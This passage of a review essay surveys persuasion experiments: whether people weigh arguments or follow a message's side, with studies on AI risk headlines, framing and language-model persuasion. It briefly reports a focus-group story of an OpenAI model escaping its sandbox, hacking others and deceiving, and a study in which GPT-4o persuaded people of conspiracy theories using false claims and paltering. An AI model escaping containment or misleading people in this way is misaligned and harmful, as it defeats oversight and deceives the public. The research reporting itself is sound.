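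| Experiment and scale | Rise for existential harm | Rise for immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 1 to 5 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| June 2024, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| June 2024, 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The increases for immediate harm, in the right-hand column, were about 45% to 64% as large as those for existential harm. They should have been about equal if readers had merely become more negative about AI, and zero if readers had responded only to what the headlines were about.

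Only the February rise for immediate harm was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but all three estimates are positive, so the headlines may have had other effects beyond their own subject that were too small to detect reliably. A reasonable guess from the June results on the five-point scale is that about half the rise for existential harm came from a generally darker view of AI and the rest was specific to the threat in the headlines.

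The general part could be more than half, because people had rated immediate harms higher to begin with and so had less room to raise those ratings. It could also be less, because some of the rise for immediate harms may have been sensible. Someone newly convinced that AI could escape human control has some reason to think it could also take more jobs.

The separate questions about likelihood and impact gave inconclusive results. In the May experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated immediate harms 0.36 points more likely on a ten-point scale but rated their impact 0.42 points lower. The lower impact rating is the best evidence in the article for the complaint about distraction, and it makes some sense, because a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But neither difference was statistically significant after correction, and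 in June both were close to zero.

The University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and take both seriously. The ratings support this, since people who rated one existential risk highly tended to rate the others highly too, and these ratings clustered separately from those for immediate harms. But people can distinguish two kinds of danger and still accept whatever they read about either. A reader who raises only her rating for extinction after seeing a headline that predicts it is following the side the headline takes, just as much as a reader who becomes more negative about AI in general.

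Brodeur and colleagues found signs of both general and specific reactions. The text about AI's electricity use lowered people's ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third of the drop in their ratings of its impact on the environment. This may have been a general reaction, but damage to the climate is also bad for humanity. The favorable text did not clearly change views of AI's impact on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues think this may be because it dealt only with buildings, while the unfavorable text dealt with AI technologies more broadly. If so, readers paid attention to the subject of each text.

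The policy results show the same pattern. The favorable text had its largest effect on the policy closest to its subject, raising support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 4.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

People who had read it also became 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot. This is harder to explain by its content, because more efficient buildings are no reason to subscribe to ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people put all these technologies in one category, "AI". But the same readers did not expect to use chatbots any more than before, so the subscription result may be due to chance.

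A randomized experiment on education better tests whether people had simply turned against AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports that 482 people received information about how AI tools might erode quantitative skills, while 511 others did not. Those who received the information came to believe, on average, that unrestricted use of AI tools harms these skills in the long run, while the comparison group continued to believe that AI helps, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The information barely changed people's demand for AI tools but increased their support for collective restrictions on them.

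People who had merely turned against AI should have wanted the tools less. This combination makes more sense if they believed the information and also thought about their own situation. A parent may think AI is bad for learning and still not want her child to be the only one without it. She would then prefer a rule that applied to everybody. The experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a message just makes people like or dislike AI, though it doesn't show that better information would have changed beliefs more.

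### Which messages people pick

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would move people to do something, such as sign a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages selected at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

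Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They and their coauthors openly want to mobilize the public. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious motive to find warnings about it ineffective. But they had already chosen jobs and relationships as promising themes after surveys in June 2025, and they present the October message test as validation of that choice.

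The test compares messages with each other and doesn't measure whether each one persuades people. People asked to pick the least compelling of four messages have to choose one, even if all four would change their minds. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, similar to the shares who worried about its effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). People who worry about all three may still think that a message about jobs is a better reason to sign a petition.

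Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it substantially lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of three messages about extinction might likewise have done better, although probably not well enough to overtake the messages about jobs.

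Trippenbach and colleagues had expected warnings about extinction to do badly, partly because of terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend the worldview they already have. They argue that most people are therefore likely to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this with AI. The nearest evidence goes against them, because Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk made readers rate the danger higher on average. Some readers may have dismissed the headlines, but not enough to offset the increase among the others.

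They also quote Scott Aaronson on how most people form opinions: "They believe what their friends believe, or what has good epistemic vibes." This is close to direction following, and they offer it as a possible reason why logical arguments about extinction have failed to catch on. Yet in their test, messages about jobs and children that described a concrete risk did better than those that appealed to what other people think. If people mostly adopt the opinions around them, the appeals to other people's opinions should have done well. But people may not know what influences them, and few like to think they copy others.

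How convincing people find a text can also differ from how much it changes their views. In Field's survey of AI experts, readers rated the passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell the most plausible and convincing, but no passage clearly changed readers' views more than the others. However, each passage had too few readers for the survey to detect much.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

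Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. Engagious held them in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

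For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Engagious's account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had considered it conjecture.

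Both rounds argued the same side, but the main reason for worrying about catastrophe changed from an appeal to authority to an actual event. This suggests that participants were responding to the content of the argument. A script promising that AI would transform health, food production and the economy was also unpersuasive, because participants did not believe many of its claims. It should have worked if people accepted whatever side they heard.

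This evidence is weak. Engagious does not report how many people took part or how far their opinions moved, and it did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also made other changes between rounds. For example, in the second script Engagious called AI dehumanizing instead of saying that it made people dumber, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious wrote the optimistic script as the "opposition" to its own case for regulation, and may not have given that side its best arguments.

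The focus groups are also among the few sources here that compare political groups. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while messages about existential risk did badly across the general public. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology but do not report separate effects for liberals and conservatives. Brodeur and colleagues do not list party among the things they measured. So these experiments show that people on average move toward the messages they read about AI, but they can't show whether supporters of the two parties respond in the same way.

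### Why a message about benefits is not a rebuttal

A favorable message and an unfavorable one differ in both the side they take and the reasons they give. Brodeur and colleagues' two groups of readers could have ended up 50 points apart because one learned about savings in buildings and the other about electricity for Google searches, or because one read that AI was good and the other that it was bad.

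The opposing texts don't contradict each other either. AI could make buildings more efficient and also use as much electricity as Ireland. A rebuttal of the unfavorable text would have to dispute one of its claims, perhaps by arguing that Google will never need to run AI on every search.

The difference matters even more for catastrophe. Suppose a person believes that AI may destroy humanity because it will become too capable to control. She then reads that AI has found new drugs and outperformed experts in several fields. These benefits are also signs of growing capability, so they could reasonably make her more afraid. A reader who thinks only in terms of good and bad news about AI would become less afraid.

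Hoes and Gilardi's benefit headlines could therefore be a useful test. If they lowered people's ratings of existential harm without disputing any reason to expect it, that would suggest that people's general attitude toward AI had changed. If the ratings stayed the same or rose, readers were probably making finer distinctions. The article gives estimates only for the existential headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have put their data in a public archive, so other researchers could check the effect of the benefit headlines.

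Even that test would not show how people respond to a rebuttal. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get either an argument for catastrophe alone or the same argument with a reply to one of its steps. AI Impacts came closest, but it added counterarguments in separate rounds of polling.

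## Experiments that change the quality of an argument but not its side

For decades, social psychologists have tested whether reasons matter by keeping a message's conclusion fixed, changing the reasons for it and seeing whether people's opinions change too. Few of these experiments concern AI, and the classic ones are about university exams.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had 145 University of Missouri students listen to a recording, supposedly to rate its sound for campus radio. Every recording argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. All the recordings had the same male speaker, eight arguments and about the same length. The strong version mostly used data, such as falling test scores that had recovered at universities with the exam. The weak version relied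 more on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

Half the students were told that the exam might begin the next year, so they might have to take it, and the other half that it would begin in ten years. The supposed source also varied between a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor and a class at a local high school.

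The table shows how much each group supported the exam afterwards, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

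Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments produced 1.1 units more support than weak ones, while the source made a difference of about 0.1. Among students who would have left long before the exam was introduced, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7.

If people followed the side a message takes, all eight groups should have ended up above the students who heard nothing, and by about the same amount. But three ended up below them. None of these drops was statistically clear, and Petty and colleagues surveyed the comparison students roughly two years after the main experiment. Still, there is no sign that the weak arguments persuaded the students with something at stake, which is what content tracking predicts.

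The students even judged the author's expertise largely by the strength of the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications 2.7 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones. Attributing the arguments to the commission instead of a high school class raised the rating by only 1.1 points.

Petty and Cacioppo built a general theory on results like these in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. People who are willing and able to think about a message take the "central route" and judge its arguments. Everyone else takes the "peripheral route" and relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise. The central route is close to content tracking, but the peripheral route is not the same as direction following, because a student who ignores the arguments and trusts a Princeton professor over a high school class is still responding to something besides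 the side the arguments take.

Many people who take surveys about AI catastrophe are probably more like the students whose exam was ten years away. Someone who earns a few dollars for reading a short text, and who expects no disaster in her lifetime, has little reason to examine a four-step argument. According to the theory, even a motivated reader will rely on cues if she lacks the knowledge to judge the arguments, and most people know little about how AI systems work.

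### What counts as a strong argument

Petty and his coauthors judged the quality of arguments by testing a pool of them on other students, rather than by asking logicians or education researchers. They called an argument strong if it mostly prompted favorable thoughts and weak if it mostly prompted objections.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) discusses a complaint about this from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If "strong" and "weak" arguments ever persuaded attentive readers equally well, a defender of the theory could reply that the arguments must not have differed in strength, so no such result could count against the theory.

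The exam study still has some value despite this complaint. The same arguments had much less effect on students who had no stake in the exam, a difference that the definition alone doesn't guarantee. The anecdote about the friend is also a poor reason by anyone's standard. But the study shows that students respond to reasons other students like, which falls well short of showing that they can recognize good ones.

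Another problem, which matters more for AI, is that the usual strong and weak arguments differ in both strength and valence (how desirable the promised consequences are), according to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. For example, students might like "the exam will raise your salary" better than "the exam will please your parents" even if the evidence for both is equally thin. Students can reasonably consider desirability when deciding whether to support an exam, but it would be a mistake to do so when estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone, because the horror of an outcome doesn't make it more probable. The exam experiments may therefore overstate how well people judge the kind of reasons that bear on p(doom).

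### Nine arguments or three

Chaiken (1980) found that people with a stake in an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and that the speaker's likability made no difference to them. This doesn't show that they were weighing the content, because a listener can notice that a speaker has a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them. Petty and colleagues pointed out this problem and avoided it by putting eight arguments in every recording.

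In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments separately, again with the senior exam. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that people who seemed to be using rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. According to *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, these were the students who expected the exam in ten years, and the quality of the arguments made no difference to them. For students who expected the exam the next year, extra arguments made the case more persuasive if the arguments were strong and less persuasive if they were weak.

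Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn the rule "length implies strength" from experience, because compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones. The rule makes some sense, since a person who can give nine reasons has probably thought about the subject more than a person who can give three. But it stops working once writers know about it and pad their texts.

Diana Mutz's remark that longer messages persuade more even when they add nothing fits this explanation, at least for readers who aren't paying much attention. But the effect isn't reliable: *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later comparison of nine arguments with three, all of middling quality, that found no significant overall difference.

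In the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, Mutz also proposed that researchers ask whether people believe the information in a message, separately from whether they change their opinion. A reader who moves toward a conclusion without believing any of the facts offered for it is probably following the side the message takes or judging the message by its length.

### The copying machine

The best-known experiment with empty reasons measured whether people agreed to a request, not whether they changed their beliefs. In the study, published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to go first at a university copying machine. The request was either small (5 pages) or large (20 pages), and came with no reason, a real one or an empty one. The table shows how many people agreed.

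| Reason | 5 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason added no information, since everyone who wants to use a copying machine has to make copies. It worked as well as the real reason when the request was small, but didn't help at all when the request was large.

People often cite only the first half of this result, as proof that any sentence with "because" in it will win agreement. The second half is evidence against that. As in the exam study, people examined the reason when agreeing would burden them. Both halves come from small groups, about 15 people each for the small request and about 25 each for the large one, so four or five people account for each of the main differences.

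Letting a stranger go first is also quite unlike accepting a claim, because a person can do it out of politeness while thinking the reason was silly. But raising one's estimate of the chance of human extinction in a survey takes no effort, so the small request may be the closer comparison. A proper test would need an empty argument for catastrophe, whereas AI Impacts' text was about music.

### Fifty-nine tests of political advertisements

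If reasons matter a lot, some messages should work much better than others. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign in a study published in 2020. They ran 59 randomized experiments with 49 advertisements and about 34,000 people, repeating the design week after week.

The average advertisement changed how favorably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive advertisements, for advertisements from candidates and outside groups, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

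This could mean that content hardly matters, or that most of the advertisements were about equally good, since campaigns pay professionals to make them and presumably don't air the worst ones. Petty and colleagues compared data with an anecdote about a friend, which is a much wider gap in quality than between two television advertisements. By late 2016, people had also heard so much about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump that another thirty-second advertisement could tell them very little, so even a careful reasoner would barely have changed their mind.

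The advertisements suggest that quality may explain little of the variation among messages people actually see, even if it matters a lot in a laboratory. The same could be true of published essays on AI catastrophe, since most of their writers can avoid arguments as bad as the one about the friend.

### The same argument in different forms

Language models have made this research much easier, because a researcher can have one model write thousands of messages and change a single feature. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background and beliefs, and some argued with the model over six turns.

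To check that only the delivery differed, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across the different forms. The persuasive effects were also similar, mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, even though the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

So tailoring and conversation added little once the argument was the same. We would expect this whether people respond to the argument or to the side it takes, because both stayed the same.

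In a fourth, more useful version, a "motivational interview", GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments and instead asked people about their own views, in the hope that they would find reasons to change them. Argyle and colleagues had expected this to work best, but it was generally the weakest and least consistent approach. It had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. It did change opinions about the classroom, perhaps because people supplied arguments of their own. This comparison isn't a clean test of whether people follow the side an argument takes either, because a model that mostly asks questions makes its side less obvious than one that argues.

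### More facts, or better ones?

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults took part, and most of them talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or concentrate on facts and evidence.

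The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Since the side was the same throughout, what the models wrote must have mattered. The 2.3-point gap is only a minimum for the effect of the reasons, because models with the basic instruction also gave plenty of them.

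Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same pattern for human persuaders. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a constrained one made about 12. The number of claims accounted for about 90% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions, and it explained them about as well among human persuaders as among versions of the AI.

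These findings are good evidence that people don't respond only to the side an argument takes. They are weaker evidence that people weigh reasons, because the number of claims is the same cue that misled the less interested students in 1984. A participant who takes many statistics as a sign that the model is knowledgeable will be more persuaded by 20 than by five, whether or not any of them supports the conclusion. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a model give 20 accurate facts that are irrelevant to its argument. If those worked nearly as well as 20 relevant ones, people would be responding mainly to the number of facts.

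Accuracy didn't seem to help. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims passed, compared with 78% under other instructions. They don't think the falsehoods themselves persuaded people, because they found no sign that inaccurate claims gave any extra advantage once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model outright to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

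### Better arguments that changed no more minds

One experiment seems to contradict this. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked about 3,300 Americans and Britons to write their position on an issue that mattered to them and their reasons for it. ChatGPT then replied to each person in the style of a social media user who disagreed. The replies used either evidence or emotion, and also varied in politeness, willingness to compromise and party.

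People thought that users who gave evidence made better arguments and knew more about politics. Those who got a reply with evidence were 6 percentage points more likely to write a high-quality answer, and they became more open to other views on the issue. But they didn't change their position any more than people who got an emotional reply, and they were just as certain of it.

We would expect roughly this result if people could tell good reasons from bad ones but either changed their opinions by the same amount after both or didn't change them at all. Everybody in the experiment received a counterargument, so there is no comparison with people who didn't read one. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that opinions on issues people choose for themselves may be unusually hard to change.

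The experiment may also have been too small. Its planned sample could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, which is as large as the whole effect Coppock expects from a typical message and twice the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found for facts. The experiment could easily have missed a two-point advantage for evidence.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

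In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took a little over eight minutes on average. A comparison group talked with the model about a neutral topic.

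Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more than in the comparison group on a 100-point scale, and 27% of participants, all of whom had started above the midpoint, ended below it. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no sign that the effect had faded.

That persistence is unusual. Coppock's effects typically shrink by half or more within ten days, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% of theirs remained after a month. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions last longer when they come from thinking about arguments, so the result fits content tracking. Politeness is also an unlikely explanation, since few people would keep up a pretense for two months.

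Two follow-ups examined why conversations with a language model reduce belief in conspiracy theories. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a machine, so the effect didn't depend on a belief that computers are impartial. In the other, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, and the conversations lost most of their effect.

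Withholding the facts is the closest anyone has come to the placebo test for a belief that people already hold. The model still took the same side and still tried to persuade, so if people were just following the direction of the argument, it should have persuaded them about as well as before. But a model that can't mention evidence may sound evasive, especially to someone who has just listed her own evidence, and that may explain part of the lost effect.

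### Arguing for the conspiracy

None of this shows that people end up believing what is true. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the model argued for the side with better evidence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore had 2,724 American participants each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it.

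| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two versions, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Its claims were less accurate when it argued for the theories, averaging 70 out of 100 in the first version compared with 79 when it argued against them. People still rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and said they had learned more from them. But debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for the theories moved only 8% that far.

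The third version suggests that people weren't just following the side the model took. The instruction to be accurate changed the model's reasons but not its side, and the effect of arguing for a theory fell by more than half. Without that result, the near-symmetry would look just like direction following, since people moved about as far toward whichever side the model was assigned.

Some of that drop came from the roughly 15% of those conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it abandoned the case once it began laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, it rose by an average of about 8 points, compared with 12 for the standard model. So roughly a third of the effect seems to have depended on the freedom to use false claims. However, the two figures come from separate experiments, and the researchers didn't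 randomly assign people between them.

There is little sign that, claim for claim, true claims persuaded people more than false ones. The truth had an advantage in the third version because a model restricted to accurate claims could make a better case against most of these theories than for them. The instruction had removed many of the falsehoods before anyone read them, and the participants hadn't become any better at spotting falsehoods themselves.

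Even then, arguing for the theories worked to some extent. Among the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the version. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model's output might include the fact that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, but leave out that nothing connects those experiments to the theory.

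Scott Alexander had the same kind of trouble with Velikovsky. If a skilled persuader can make a false theory look as well supported as a true one, a reader who responds faithfully to an argument's content will be wrong about as often as the persuader wants her to be. Responding to apparent evidence helps her find the truth only if something checks that evidence, such as her own knowledge, a fact-checker or an opponent with a chance to reply.

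The experiment included such a reply. After hearing the case for a theory, people learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims one by one. In the first version of the experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. AI Impacts' readers had also finished below their starting point after counterarguments. Here the participants had a good reason to end lower, because if an advocate had to lie, the honest case was probably weak. They also knew by then what the researchers wanted them to think, so a demand effect may account for part of the drop.

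Accuracy would be harder to enforce in an argument about AI catastrophe. A fact-checker can look up whether a model really escaped its test environment, but the four-step argument depends mostly on forecasts that nobody can look up, such as whether people will work out how to give AI systems goals that fit with human welfare. Advocates on either side can therefore fill an essay with facts about today's systems and leave readers to guess how much they can infer from those facts about future ones.

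## Experiments in which readers meet both sides

A misleading argument does less harm when an opponent can reply, provided readers can tell who has the better case. Their estimates of the risk may rise and then fall again whether or not they can tell.

Experiments that pair a strong case with a weak one are more useful. If readers respond to the content of the arguments, they should end up nearer the stronger side, whichever text comes first. If they respond to the side each text takes, they should end up about where they started, or nearer the side they read last.

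### A strong case against a weak one

Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they randomly varied which frames people read and how often. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. For one issue, a proposal to limit urban growth, the strong frames were that limits would preserve open space (in favor) and that they would have economic costs (against). The weak frames were about building a sense of community (in favor) and whether voters are competent to decide such questions (against).

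Strong frames on opposite sides roughly canceled each other out. When readers saw a strong frame on one side and a weak one on the other, they generally sided with the strong one, even if they saw the weak one twice and the strong one once. Readers who only counted messages would have sided with the weak frame in that case.

The strength of a frame mattered most to people who already knew something about the issue, who compared the frames. Repetition had more influence on people who knew less. This is discouraging for arguments about AI catastrophe, because most readers know little about the subject.

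Chong and Druckman identified the strong frames by asking other people how effective each frame was, so Daniel O'Keefe's objection to the university exam studies applies here too. As with the exam arguments, people may have preferred one frame because they cared more about its subject, such as open space, not because it was better supported.

Repetition may also matter more when people judge single claims. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) found that people who accept climate science were more likely to think a claim true if they had seen it before. The increase was about the same for skeptical claims as for scientific ones. Seeing a claim again gives people no new reason to believe it, so this effect is hard to explain as a response to the claim's content.

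### When the two sides arrive at different times

Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) examined what happens when people get opposing messages at different times. One of its experiments was about the Patriot Act, the law that expanded American surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some people read the argument that the law helps to catch terrorists together with the argument that it threatens civil liberties. Others read one argument first and the other more than a week later.

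The opposing messages largely canceled out when people read them together. When people read them at separate times, most sided with the later one, mainly because the effect of the first had faded. If each message moves a reader five points toward its side, the first message's effect would shrink to about two points by the time the second arrived, at the rate of decay that Coppock estimates. The reader would then finish about three points on the second message's side.

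If readers see the messages days apart and the latest one sways them most, that is weak evidence that they follow the side a message takes rather than its argument, because people who weigh reasons carefully also forget them. The same result would be stronger evidence if they read the messages in a single sitting.

Some people did resist the later message. Chong and Druckman asked one group to rate, as they read, how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. This encouraged them to form an opinion on the spot, and they gave more weight to what they had read first. Another group rated how "dynamic" the wording was, and the latest message had much more influence on them. People given neither instruction behaved more like the second group.

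The people who kept their first opinion were not necessarily better reasoners. They formed it after hearing only one side, and the order in which a researcher presents two cases doesn't affect which is right.

### Coppock's two-sided experiments

In his book, Coppock analyzes three experiments with two-sided messages: the one on the Patriot Act, one on free trade, and his and Guess's redesign of the death-penalty study. His theory implies that if two opposing messages are equally persuasive, and each moves every group by the same amount, a person who reads both should end up where she began, whatever her party, and the parties should remain as far apart as before. Coppock suspects that the gaps between groups come mainly from group cues and from differences in the information each group happens to see.

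The results of Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage video experiment, though it is not among the three, come close to this pattern. Among supporters of a higher minimum wage, the group that saw one video on each side wanted a wage within 15 cents of the midpoint between the wages wanted by the group that saw two favorable videos and the group that saw two unfavorable ones. Among opponents, the difference was within five cents. Both content tracking and direction following predict this if the videos on each side were about equally good.

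The two sides were less evenly matched on free trade. Michael Hiscox, who ran the original experiment, found in 2006 that Americans were about 17% less likely to favor more trade if the question began by mentioning job losses. An introduction about lower prices did not raise support. If such effects add up, giving each side one sentence would favor the critics of trade. The simplest form of direction following can't explain the difference, because each introduction made its side equally clear. But this doesn't show that people recognized the better argument, because they may just react more strongly to bad news than to good.

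### Climate change, where the answer is known

Unlike these issues, climate change has an answer that researchers can mark as correct, because scientists have established that human activity is warming the planet. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) surveyed the same Americans in four waves and randomly varied which articles they read. The last wave had 2,898 participants. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change.

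The gains did not last. In George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022), Porter calls them "fleeting" and reports that articles casting doubt on the science "all but eliminated" them. The researchers' journal article makes a slightly milder claim, that the gains decayed over time and skeptical opinion pieces could weaken them further. Coverage of the political fight over climate change did not have this effect, so apparently readers had to see the other side argued, not just hear that politicians disagree.

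This result counts against the expectation that the better case will win, but the order of the articles may have affected it. In the sequence that George Washington University describes, readers saw the skeptical articles after the scientific ones, when the effect of the scientific articles was already fading. The scientific articles might have had more influence if they had come last. The university also reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after the skeptical articles, but Republicans were more skeptical to begin with, so this doesn't show that the articles changed their views more.

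One article may change readers' views only slightly, so there may be little change to undo. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes an experiment with 935 climate skeptics, most of whom read one of 60 newspaper articles on climate, and the rest a control article. The climate articles moved an overall index of beliefs, policy support and behavior by only 0.07 standard deviations, slightly less than Coppock's typical effect. Belief that the problem is urgent rose by 0.23.

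Another experiment, with 2,167 people, tested a true claim against a false one. According to *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about 20 percentage points. A false message denying the consensus lowered the estimates by 9 points when people saw it alone. When people saw both, the gain from the true message disappeared.

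If the two effects had added up, people who saw both messages would have ended about 11 points higher than people who saw neither. The false message took away roughly 20 points instead of 9, so it did more than push people a fixed distance toward its side. It worked as a rebuttal because it disputed the claim that the true message made. A reader who can't tell which message to trust may sensibly decide that she has learned nothing and return to her earlier estimate. She is then responding to content, even though the false message has led her to give up a correct belief.

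Warning readers in advance that politically motivated groups spread misinformation preserved some of the gain. The false message took the same side with or without the warning, so readers were responding to more than the side it took. The warning also made the researchers' view obvious, so readers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect).

Presenting the two sides as equals can mislead readers. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes how journalists can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus by presenting both sides when most credible sources are on one. In an experiment reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, such coverage lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, but stating the actual consensus alongside it offset this effect. Readers presumably took equal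 space to mean that scientists were evenly divided. A debate about AI catastrophe could create the same impression, although experts do disagree about that subject.

### Tweets about AI art

One experiment on AI included a two-sided message, though its subject was art. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 and randomly showed each either one of four real tweets about AI image generators or no tweet. Participants then answered three questions about whether they supported AI art, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 0 to 4.

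| Tweet | Effect on support (standard error) |
|---|---|
| The founder of an AI image company: AI art "is real art" | +0.23 (0.09) |
| An artist: AI images look human-made, and "I am extremely concerned" | −0.28 (0.09) |
| CNN: artists are furious that AI was trained on their work | −0.16 (0.09) |
| *The New York Times*: an AI image won a prize, artists objected, and the winner defended himself | −0.08 (0.09) |

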